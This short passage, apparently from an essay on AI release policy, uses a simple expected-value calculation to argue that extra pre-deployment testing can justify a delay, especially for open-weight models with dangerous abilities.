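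Even a mediocre test can justify a delay. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden problem, and two more weeks of testing would find that problem half the time. The extra testing has a 5% chance of preventing the harm, so it is worthwhile if the harm would be more than 20 times as bad as the delay. An annoying fault that a developer can fix in a day probably would not meet that threshold. But if a model with open weights has a dangerous ability, those two weeks are the developer's last chance to correct it.
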